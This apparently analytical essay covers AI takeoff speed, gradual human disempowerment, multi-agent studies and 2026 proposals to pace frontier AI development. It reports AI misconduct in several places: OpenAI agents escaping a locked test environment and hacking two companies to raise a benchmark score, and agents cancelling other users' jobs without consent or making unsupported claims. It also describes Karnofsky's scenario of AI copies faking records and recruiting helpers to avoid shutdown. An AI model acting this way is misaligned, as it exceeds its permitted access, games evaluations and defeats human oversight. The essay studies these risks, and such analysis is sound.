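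In The Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, the host reports Srinivasan's view that AI must live in symbiosis with people because computers can't replicate without human help. The host disagreed with him about how independent AI would become over the next five to ten years. Human help is necessary today, but it will matter less as robots take over the work of mines and factories.

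Srinivasan describes a balance of power between fusions but says much less about the balance between people and AI inside each one. If a hundred companies hand their decisions to equally good AI systems, no company dominates the others, yet people decide very little. He also accepts that someone may overcome the limits that now make AI depend on people. Ramez Naam's *Two AI futures to choose from* has the same gap. Naam prefers a "Plural" world, in which billions of people have powerful AI, to a "Singleton" world with one supremely powerful system. But wide access to AI doesn't guarantee that its users will keep making the decisions.

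The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that a single brilliant mind might not get very far, because individual cognitive ability is different from the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes clever engineers, but also mines, factories, instruments and power stations. Some groups of people who lived more than 20,000 years ago may have had brains 15% to 20% larger than today's average, yet they could not build spacecraft, so most of humanity's progress must have come from its tools and culture. On this view, human thinking is only one of many bottlenecks, and an AI system that outthinks everybody will still be held back by the time it takes to supply metal and electricity.

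Vinding expects growth to continue roughly along existing trends. He points out that the world economy grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s but only about 3% in the 2010s, although computers had long been far better than people at arithmetic and memory. That is weak evidence about AI that can do nearly all mental work, because people still had to do everything the computers couldn't. Vinding also says that tools contribute a growing share of technological progress while humans become a smaller part of the network. His argument counts against a sudden takeover by one machine, but a gradual loss of human influence fits his model quite well.

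The most developed version of this argument comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They distinguish what AI can do from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people gained power over the planet through knowledge and tools, with hardly any change in their biology, and that AI is one more tool. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but doubt that AI acting alone will be meaningfully more capable than people acting with AI.

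"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that more and more jobs will consist of directing and controlling AI. Instead of having a person approve every decision, it favors audits, monitoring, strict limits on what each system can access, and circuit breakers that stop a system automatically. It argues that requiring approval for every decision would either reduce the person to a rubber stamp or lose business to a less careful rival. It also predicts that adoption will take decades. Factories needed nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity because their owners had to redesign them first.

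Narayanan and Kapoor admit that chess is an exception, since a human partner can hardly improve on the machine's move. They predict that few real tasks will be like chess. But AI's results in mathematics in 2026 suggest that such tasks are becoming more common, at least where a computer can check the answer.

The argument has since shifted a little. In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He divided software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody is accountable for. AI compresses the writing, which was only about a third of the work. The engineer becomes something like a crane operator, controlling a machine that does the heavy lifting. Narayanan described a race between people with AI and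 AI acting alone, and said that AI owning and running companies would be dystopian even if the AI were aligned. He said preventing that would take policy, politics and a lot of hard work, whereas the 2025 essay had expected market forces to do most of it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the view in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. In their view, institutions provide stability and need serious reform. They want alignment to be only one of several defences, and think society's resilience should become central. None of this depends on AI progress levelling off. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already warned that people who adopted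 their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it.

*AI is not normal technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor go too quickly from "the effects arrive gradually" to "AI resembles earlier technologies". The criticism is fair, because a machine that can replace its operator might spread as slowly as electricity and still leave people in a very different position than electricity did.

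### Tenfold output and a tenth of the work

"Humanity's capability" can mean what people could do without AI, what they can do with it, or how much of the important work and decision-making they still do themselves. One of these can rise while another falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, 90 of them through people's work. Some years later it produces 1,000, 100 of them through people's work. People now produce more than before, but their share of the total has fallen from 90% to 10%.

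| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| People's contribution | 90 | 100 |
| AI's contribution | 10 | 900 |
| Human share | 90% | 10% |
| Output lost if all AI stopped | 10% | 90% |

People do slightly more than before, and as long as AI serves them, they can achieve ten times as much. Someone judging only by living standards would see no problem. When Srinivasan and Narayanan describe AI as an amplifier, they are referring to how much people can achieve with it.

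Whether people can realistically switch AI off depends on what they can do without it. At the start, a government could shut down every AI system, and the country would get through the bad recession that followed. Later, a shutdown would eliminate nine tenths of output, perhaps including the systems that deliver food. The actual loss would probably be greater, because the 100 units people produce themselves would also depend on AI. A threat to switch AI off would then hardly be credible, even if the off switch worked perfectly.

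The share of work people do affects how closely they can supervise AI. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth of the effort of doing it, then when people do 90 units of work and AI does 10, checking all of AI's work takes one of people's 90 units. Once people do 100 units and AI does 900, it takes 90 of their 100. The share also affects people's bargaining power, since a strike by people who do 10% of the work is much easier to ignore than one by people who do 90%.

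People can do a small share of the work and still keep control. The owners of a shipping company do almost none of the sailing, but they can dismiss the captain. To do that, they need honest information about the ship, enough knowledge to judge it, and a court that will enforce their decision. Which tenth of the work people keep also matters, because they are much safer if it includes commanding the army and appointing judges than if it consists of jobs like acting and massage.

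### What happens to people's own skills

People who rely on AI can fail to develop the skills they would need to supervise it. In a field experiment published in *PNAS* in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students and gave some of them GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Another group used a version, designed with teachers' help, that gave hints instead of answers. Their practice scores rose by 127%, and the harm on the exam largely disappeared.

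Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They gave 52 mostly junior engineers tasks using an unfamiliar programming library and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about debugging, a skill people need to check AI-written code. The AI users were not significantly faster at the tasks. Those who asked the assistant to explain ideas learned more than those who let it write the code.

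These experiments measured learning, and the evidence that experts lose skills they already have is weaker. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in 2025 of experienced doctors in Poland who examined patients' bowels for growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found such growths 28.4% of the time before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was not randomized, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the difference.

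A civilisation can lose many skills, such as doing long division by hand, without harm. But Narayanan's crane operator has to notice when the machine is wrong. If people learn judgement by doing the routine work first, a generation that never does it may be poor at supervising it. Results from the Turkish tutor that gave hints suggest that good design can prevent much of this, but a company under pressure to finish a project has little reason to choose the version that withholds the answer.

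### Hundreds of millions of copies

Comparing a new AI system with a whole civilisation also assumes that the new system is alone. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, disputed this in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He argued that AI no cleverer than people could rival humanity through numbers, because training a model takes vastly more computing power than running it. Drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra, he estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, and more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google.

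The figure is old and very uncertain. Models now use much more computing power while they reason, so each copy costs more to run. But the starting number matters less than it seems, because the world's capacity to run AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that pace, one million copies would become nearly 100 million in three years.

Karnofsky doesn't think a balance of power between companies would help if their AI systems shared goals that people don't have and worked together. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of AI compared with that of people. He doubts that people could simply unplug the servers, because the systems might recruit human allies to rent other servers for them, or fake the records of what they were doing. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems would want to cooperate against people, and leaves the reasons for other essays.

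He agrees with Srinivasan that a world with very little AI could be more dangerous in many ways, because one system could copy itself with hardly any competition for servers. But they disagree about whose side the other AI systems would take in a world with many of them.

### Whether AI systems check one another

No experiment has settled whether gradual integration keeps humanity collectively capable, but in autumn 2026 three studies tested how well groups of AI agents serve a common interest. *Aligning AI Teams* (Siddarth Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, so the result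 showed which goal they gave up.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and small for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's general ability was therefore a poor guide to how its teams behaved.

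The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own part. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, noticed fewer harms to patients, and were less likely to repair the ones they noticed. Across all the models, single agents had a 24-point advantage, which shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for those behaviours. The explanation worked less well on the news task.

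Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent responsibility for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. This fits better with Narayanan and Kapoor's trust in well-designed institutions than with the expectation that having many AI systems will produce safety.

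*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied a setting closer to a world in which everyone has their own AI. It compared one agent serving everybody with a group of agents each serving one person, in 77 scenarios where several people had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. When the groups shared a computing budget, Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single coordinator achieved 64%. Many agents in the larger groups never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the proportion that did fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

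Some agents also treated other people's interests badly. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, which Opus 5 never did. When groups of Claude agents arranged shared orders and bookings, they made unsupported claims about people in more than half the runs.

Better rules often improved results. Instructions to book urgent patients promptly and to act on information from relatives raised the success rate of Opus 5's clinic groups from about 70% to 95%, well above the coordinator's 84%. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages helped with shared orders. But each setting needed its own remedy, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that nobody may be in a position to impose one when agents meet in real-world use.

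Copies of one model are also weak checks on each other because they tend to make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they split up well between the options. When every agent in a group of OpenAI's Sol received the same number in its instructions, the group completed 5.1 jobs on average. When each agent received a different number, the group completed 7.25. Added up across all groups, the agents' choices were nearly the same in both cases, so the different numbers apparently helped by stopping the agents in each group from all moving together. A flaw in one widely used model could likewise mislead every copy at once, including the copies meant to catch it.

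These results also weaken Karnofsky's scenario, because agents that can't share a calendar would have trouble conspiring. That may change, since customers want agents that coordinate well, and agents with that skill could collude more easily. The studies also didn't test whether AI systems would stop another one that attacks people, which is what Srinivasan's balance of power most depends on.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

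People could end up with little say even if AI systems never conspire. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well largely because they need people to function. Voting and consumer choice also help, but they may matter less than this dependence, which is easy to overlook because it has never ended.

In the economy, companies and workers depend on each other. Companies pay wages because they need workers, and workers spend those wages on things they want, which companies then produce. About 60% of national income in the United States goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what people want. A manager who dislikes this can do little alone, because a rival that lets AI make faster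 and better decisions will take her customers. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them easier to replace.

Culture also depends on people, because ideas and customs need people to spread them. An ideology that ruins its followers therefore tends to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues think this limit could disappear if AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what there is to read and watch. Their small example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the text went into the training data of later models, some of which would imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

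States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this gave rulers a reason to educate them and grant them rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. A government that gets its money from taxes on AI companies and its security from machines has much less reason to listen to its citizens. Many countries that live on oil revenue are autocracies, which gives some idea of what could follow. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

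Kulveit and his co-authors argue that the pressures in these systems reinforce each other, which makes it harder to use one system to rescue another, for instance by voting for laws that protect jobs. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers.

At first people might grow richer while their share of decisions shrinks, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to get food and energy even though the economy looked rich by standard measures. Both could happen without any AI system disobeying its owner.

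The paper describes a mechanism without measuring it, and so far the job market gives it little support. Narayanan points out that the number of radiologists has grown and the number of translators has held roughly steady, even though AI has become good at much of their work. But in a model that Kulveit's group uses, wages rise while AI automates part of the work, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Healthy employment in 2026 therefore fits both views. A sustained fall in labour's share of income, which has been stable for over a century, would be much better evidence for disempowerment.

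The two sides also disagree about what competition rewards. Narayanan and Kapoor say that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, while Kulveit and his co-authors say that companies with strict human oversight will fall behind. Both could be right at different times. Careful companies have the advantage as long as the mistakes their human checkers catch would hurt them more than the delays do. Once AI makes fewer mistakes than its checkers, oversight puts a company at a disadvantage, and competition begins to discourage it.

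### Whether law and property would protect people

Matthew Barnett is more hopeful because he thinks people can be safe without being the most capable beings around. He expects AI systems to operate within existing laws and markets, and to prefer trading with people to fighting them. Retired people are already in a similar position. They no longer produce much, and younger people could easily overpower them, but they live on their savings and pensions because the law protects both. AI systems that do business with one another will also want secure property and enforceable contracts. If they let the courts take people's property unjustly, they might weaken the rules that protect their own.

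The comparison with pensioners has limits. Pensioners can vote, most of them have relatives who work, and most workers expect to retire one day, whereas an AI system has no prospect of becoming human. Courts have also often protected some owners while helping to dispossess others, including many colonised peoples. Kulveit and colleagues note that societies have seized property and revoked rights within a few years, even when they still depended on human labour. A legal system that AI-run companies need for their contracts could keep enforcing those contracts after it had stopped protecting people.

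Secure property may not be enough either, if AI companies outbid people for land and energy. Suppose a family's savings grow by 5% a year while the cost of necessities grows by 10%. After 20 years, the savings will buy about 39% of what they used to, even if none of the family's property is ever taken. The family would do better if it owned shares in the companies bidding up prices. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for people who already own a good deal of capital. Most people live mainly by selling their labour, and a legal right to sell it does not guarantee that anyone will buy it.

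## Whether speeding up now makes the takeoff slower

People can consistently want AI sooner and count on a slow takeoff to keep it safe, as long as they want progress to be fast before human-level AI and slow after it. Some also argue that speeding up now would make the takeoff slower, which would make speeding up a safety measure.

### The compute-overhang argument

Sam Altman made this case in February 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He considered four futures, in which AGI comes soon or late and the takeoff after it is fast or slow. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest was an early AGI with a slow takeoff. An early arrival seemed to make coordination easier, and it would leave "less of a compute overhang", or less unused computing power. The argument has four steps:

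1. Chipmakers add to the world's computing power every year, even when AI research is going badly.
2. The later researchers find a method for human-level AI, the more chips they can use it on from the first day.
3. More chips allow more copies, faster copies or a much bigger successor, so the takeoff is more abrupt.
4. If researchers find the method early, AI needs most of the suitable chips from the start and can expand only as fast as factories make more.

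Suppose the method lets 1,000 chips do the work of one human researcher, and the world has a million suitable chips, a number that grows 2.5-fold a year. If someone finds the method today, the world gets 1,000 AI researchers now, 2,500 next year and about 98,000 in five years. If someone finds it in five years, all 98,000 arrive at once. Early discovery gives people five years to get used to smaller numbers, while late discovery gives them five more years without human-level AI. Altman preferred early discovery, but someone who thinks alignment needs a long time could reasonably prefer late discovery.

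A reader of Altman's post found his reasoning odd for another reason. In 2023 AI companies were nowhere near the limit of what they could spend on chips, so they could still have increased that spending greatly after a breakthrough. They have less room to do so now that the biggest cloud companies are borrowing to build data centres. Altman's argument may therefore apply better in 2026 than it did in 2023.

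### Losing a year and regaining half

Paul Christiano made a more careful version of the argument in 2023. He thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring very powerful AI only half a year closer. Companies also have to raise money, train people and build products, which takes time however impressive the latest model is.

Suppose powerful AI would otherwise arrive in ten years, and researchers find a shortcut that gives them next year's models today. By Christiano's guess, powerful AI would then arrive in nine and a half years. People would lose a year with the weaker models, but they would have nine and a half years between the better models and powerful AI instead of nine. If time with the better models is twice as useful for safety work as time with the weaker ones, the extra half year exactly makes up for the lost year.

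The break-even point depends on how much of the lost year comes back:

| Part of the lost year regained later | How many times more valuable later time must be |
| --- | --- |
| 75% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 10% | 10 |
| None | No value is high enough |

Christiano did not side with the accelerationists, though. He thought faster progress had probably gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, and that the effect he described offset much of the harm but not all of it. He said he might change his mind if good safety work turned out to require studying more capable systems.

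A researcher at AI Impacts replied with preliminary, unpublished data on AI and other technologies, stressing that the analysis was rough. In that data, a big advance didn't seem to slow later progress. If AI works the same way, a shortcut that skips a year of progress brings powerful AI a full year closer, and the bottom row of the table applies.

The result could be even worse, because an impressive model attracts money that might otherwise have gone elsewhere. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in a year. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, but it suggests that an exciting product can also speed up the slow parts of the process.

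### Why early speed may not buy time

Altman's own plans drew the same objection. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* argued that it was inconsistent for him to rush AI development to avoid a large stock of chips while trying to have far more chips made. Its author later noted that OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025.

Chips that are busy serving customers can still be part of an overhang, because companies can use them to run a better model the next day. One could defend Altman by saying that chips in constant use are not an overhang, but that use limits the next jump only if companies would rather keep serving customers than exploit a breakthrough.

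Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, answer the overhang argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that better algorithms can create an overhang even when every chip is busy. An AI system that needs much of the world's computing power might discover how to run a thousand better systems on the same chips. They think there is a lot of room for this, since a human body runs on about 100 watts, a millionth of what a 100-megawatt data centre uses.

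They also make Holden Karnofsky's point that finishing training can free enough chips to run a huge number of copies of the model, which applies whether AGI comes early or late. Their comparison with evolution is less convincing. They say the change from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence was gradual for our ancestors but much too quick for other animals to adapt. This shows that a smooth change can still be too fast, but it is little evidence of how fast AI will change.

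Their main objection is that building AI sooner doesn't teach anyone how to make it care about what its designers want. Some alignment research may also have to happen in sequence. If it takes five discoveries, each needing a year and building on the one before, extra researchers in the final year can't make up for losing the other four. Christiano's point that later time is more valuable applies only to work that people can still finish in the time left.

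A commenter on another discussion defended hurrying with a calculation. In one imagined world, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and hurrying lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, and hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If both worlds are equally likely, hurrying gives a 25% chance of survival and caution gives 3%. Nearly all the difference comes from the guess of 50%. Anyone who thinks that lost research time matters more than overhangs would assign the 50% to caution, and the same calculation would favour caution.

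### A half-serious case for switching sides

*PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides* gives accelerationists a political reason to slow down. It argues that public opinion determines how fast AI can develop, and that visible disasters move public opinion more than statistics do. Nuclear power is safer than fossil fuels, yet it stagnated after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Accelerationists who think in decades should therefore accept some caution now, to avoid an accident that would bring a long and sweeping slowdown. By the same logic, safety campaigners such as PauseAI, a movement to halt frontier AI development, should worry that preventing small accidents will let development continue smoothly towards a fatal one.

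The author then tells anyone who liked the idea to check the post's date, as in an April Fool's joke, and warns against playing clever games with AI safety. One reader rejected the advice to safety campaigners but still thought e/acc would do better by accepting a slowdown now. Another pointed out that the nuclear accidents all involved peaceful uses, so the comparison leaves out arms races. Governments kept building nuclear weapons long after they stopped building many power stations, and they might keep building military AI after a public backlash too.

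### How fast an economy can adapt

A different argument concerns what people gain from speed. A version from 2023 has four premises:

1. There is a maximum rate at which an economy can adapt to new technology.
2. Progress beyond that rate brings no extra social or economic benefit.
3. It does bring extra costs and risks.
4. AI is already progressing faster than that rate.

The conclusion is that AI should slow down to the rate at which the economy can adapt. The argument for the first premise is that employees have contracts, degrees take three to six years, and people change jobs every five to ten. The economy might therefore need five to ten years to absorb the first ChatGPT, but GPT-4 appeared in Microsoft's Bing about three months after ChatGPT's release. The proposal was to limit growth in the compute used for the largest training runs to 58% a year. Under that limit, GPT-4 would have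 come out in 2029.

The second premise is the weakest. A company that starts using AI in 2026 can skip the models of 2022, just as many countries adopted mobile phones without first building a full landline network. One critic imagined sending a crate of modern pocket calculators to NASA in 1960. Its engineers already knew the mathematics and would have used the calculators almost immediately. The author replied that a sudden reallocation of jobs does more damage than a gradual one, which supports the third premise but not the second.

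Whether adaptation is a bottleneck or a delay also matters. If a hospital can absorb only one new AI system every three years, it gains nothing from the systems released in between. But if every medical discovery takes ten years to reach patients, making a discovery two months later delays treatment by two months, and some patients will die waiting. Marc Andreessen's argument that slower AI means more deaths holds up in the second situation. It is much weaker in the first, which is closer to his more recent remark about the messy reality of 8 billion people.

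AI companies are an exception to the first premise, because they can use a new model in their own research within days. Slow adoption elsewhere won't hold back AI that improves AI, so the gap between the technology and society's ability to deal with it may keep growing.

### The pacing letter

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the incident led OpenAI to pause its model training, and Altman said afterwards, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". This needn't contradict his 2023 post if the reason for arriving early was to have time to slow down during the takeoff.

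A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The next day, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported over 1,200 signatures, and the total later reached 1,386. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories explain that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world has no means of slowing down together.

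Many signatories don't want AI progress to be slow by ordinary standards. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy and signed the letter, said the slowdown he had in mind would be temporary and lead to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Zvi Mowshowitz collected this remark and others in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Daniel Eth, who co-wrote the Forethought study of software progress, compared a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off.

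If Ball is right about what pacing involves, accelerationists who expect gradual progress have little reason to oppose it, because the limit would never slow the progress they predict. They could still object to the cost of the inspections, or to the power the system would give whoever runs it.

The need for a limit depends on how much progress would speed up without one. The economist Samuel Hammond fitted a straight line to the timing of recent releases, which predicted a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. He doubted that this schedule made sense and suspected that companies would keep most of the models private. In early December companies were still releasing models every few weeks, so his line looks like a poor guide to public releases, at least.

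The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster innovation, took the letter seriously but did not accept all of it. Its analysts Fist and Khan identified three claims in it: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. They thought the evidence on the first claim was still unclear, but strong enough to justify preparations that would do little harm if the danger never came.

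Under Fist and Khan's version of pacing, the government would first work out which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and at what threshold. Companies would then have incentives to move people and chips from that research to safety work and to spreading useful AI through the economy. Fist and Khan think innovation as a whole need not slow down and could even speed up. They also warn that if nobody prepares, a frightened public may demand a cruder policy, such as the proposed ban on AI data centres. This warning is similar to the serious half of the essay about switching sides.

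A reader noticed that one of the seven goals in Fist and Khan's plan, extending the American lead in AI, seems to require the rapid progress that the other goals would restrain. Fist and Khan want the lead because it gives the United States more time to be careful, but rivals who see it growing may hurry as well.

### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Dario Amodei called for pacing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Studying the dangers of AI on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believed that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Like Christiano, Amodei thinks extra time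 is more useful when AI is more advanced, but he concludes that models are now advanced enough for it to help.

He published a more detailed proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), on 30 November. It suggested a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and wider pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. He still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

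Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days on its own and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the delay to move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time these steps would buy, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. All the figures are medians with wide uncertainty:

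| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates this.

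Repeated waits delay a company by less than their total length, because research continues with the older model. Suppose a new model makes research twice as fast. In a 14-day wait, the company does as much with the old model as it would have done in seven days with the new one, so it loses only seven days. The more a new model speeds up research, the more time the company loses by waiting, so the rule causes the longest delays when progress is accelerating fastest.

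In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found the 14 days absurdly short. He compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was offering to slow to 85. Lifland was kinder about the offer, but thinks aligning superhuman AI will take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal with China.

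The overhang argument also applies to pacing. If companies stopped training bigger models for two years while the world's AI computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, they would have about six times as much when they resumed. This is a serious objection to a long halt with no plan for ending it, but it has little force against Amodei's proposal, because computing power grows only about 25% in 90 days. A longer slowdown would also need limits on chips, or a gradual restart.

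### Sacks's objection

VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports that David Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture, meaning that big AI companies want rules that would protect them from smaller competitors. In October he had already criticised a draft bill by Anthropic that would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but expected it to cover many startups eventually.

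Sacks has a point that the proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ calculations is already out of date. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he puts the leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times the cutoff. GPT-4 probably exceeded it in 2023. But a higher cutoff would also go out of date. If training methods keep getting about three times more efficient each year, a developer will be able to match today's best models with 10²⁵ calculations in a little over four years.

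The charge of regulatory capture fits some parts of the plan better than others. A $20 million audit would hardly matter to OpenAI but could ruin a startup. But the waiting period mostly restrains whoever has the most capable new model and lets rivals catch up, so a company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose it.

Some people who aren't accelerationists also distrust Anthropic's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of the big technology companies, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and he objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf shares Sacks's suspicion of the company but draws the opposite conclusion, that regulators should have more power over it.

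Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products do. The European Union's strict liability rules for AI take effect on 9 December 2026, as Constantin reported. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), says that companies that obey new safety laws should still be liable for harm, but that liability alone is not enough. The threat of a lawsuit works best against damage that a company could survive and pay for, and does little to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company many times over or leave no court to hear the case.

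### Who would set the pace, and how

Each company now sets its own pace and can drop its promises when a rival gets ahead. Hammond would let the companies agree on delays through a consortium, with a narrow exemption from antitrust law. That could start quickly, but Sacks calls this kind of arrangement a cartel. Amodei wants a government agency to have the final say. An international agreement would cover the most developers but be the hardest to reach. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September that China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic".

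In June, Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months. If he and Lifland are both about right, a 60-to-90-day waiting period would use up between two fifths and four fifths of that lead before AI could do nearly all office work. The United States could probably accept that loss on its own, but it could not slow down for the many years Lifland thinks necessary unless China did too.

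Whoever sets the pace also needs something to measure, and every candidate has a weakness:

| What the rule limits | What inspectors would check | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of a new model for AI research | When training ended and research use began | Companies could split one big improvement into many small ones |
| Compute for AI research | How many chips the researchers use | Better algorithms get more from the same chips |
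| Compute for a training run | The number of calculations | The right cutoff keeps moving |
| A model's abilities | Test scores and evidence of safety | Models may recognise tests, and experts disagree about what counts as safe |

Lifland prefers limits on research compute to rules based on models' abilities, because he thinks nobody can yet judge reliably whether a very capable model is safe, and chips are easier to count. But AI progress could still speed up under such a limit if researchers learned more from each experiment. Inspectors would probably have to track abilities as well, even if only to decide when to tighten the limit. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that evaluators inside a company can do this, though the public could not check most of what they found.
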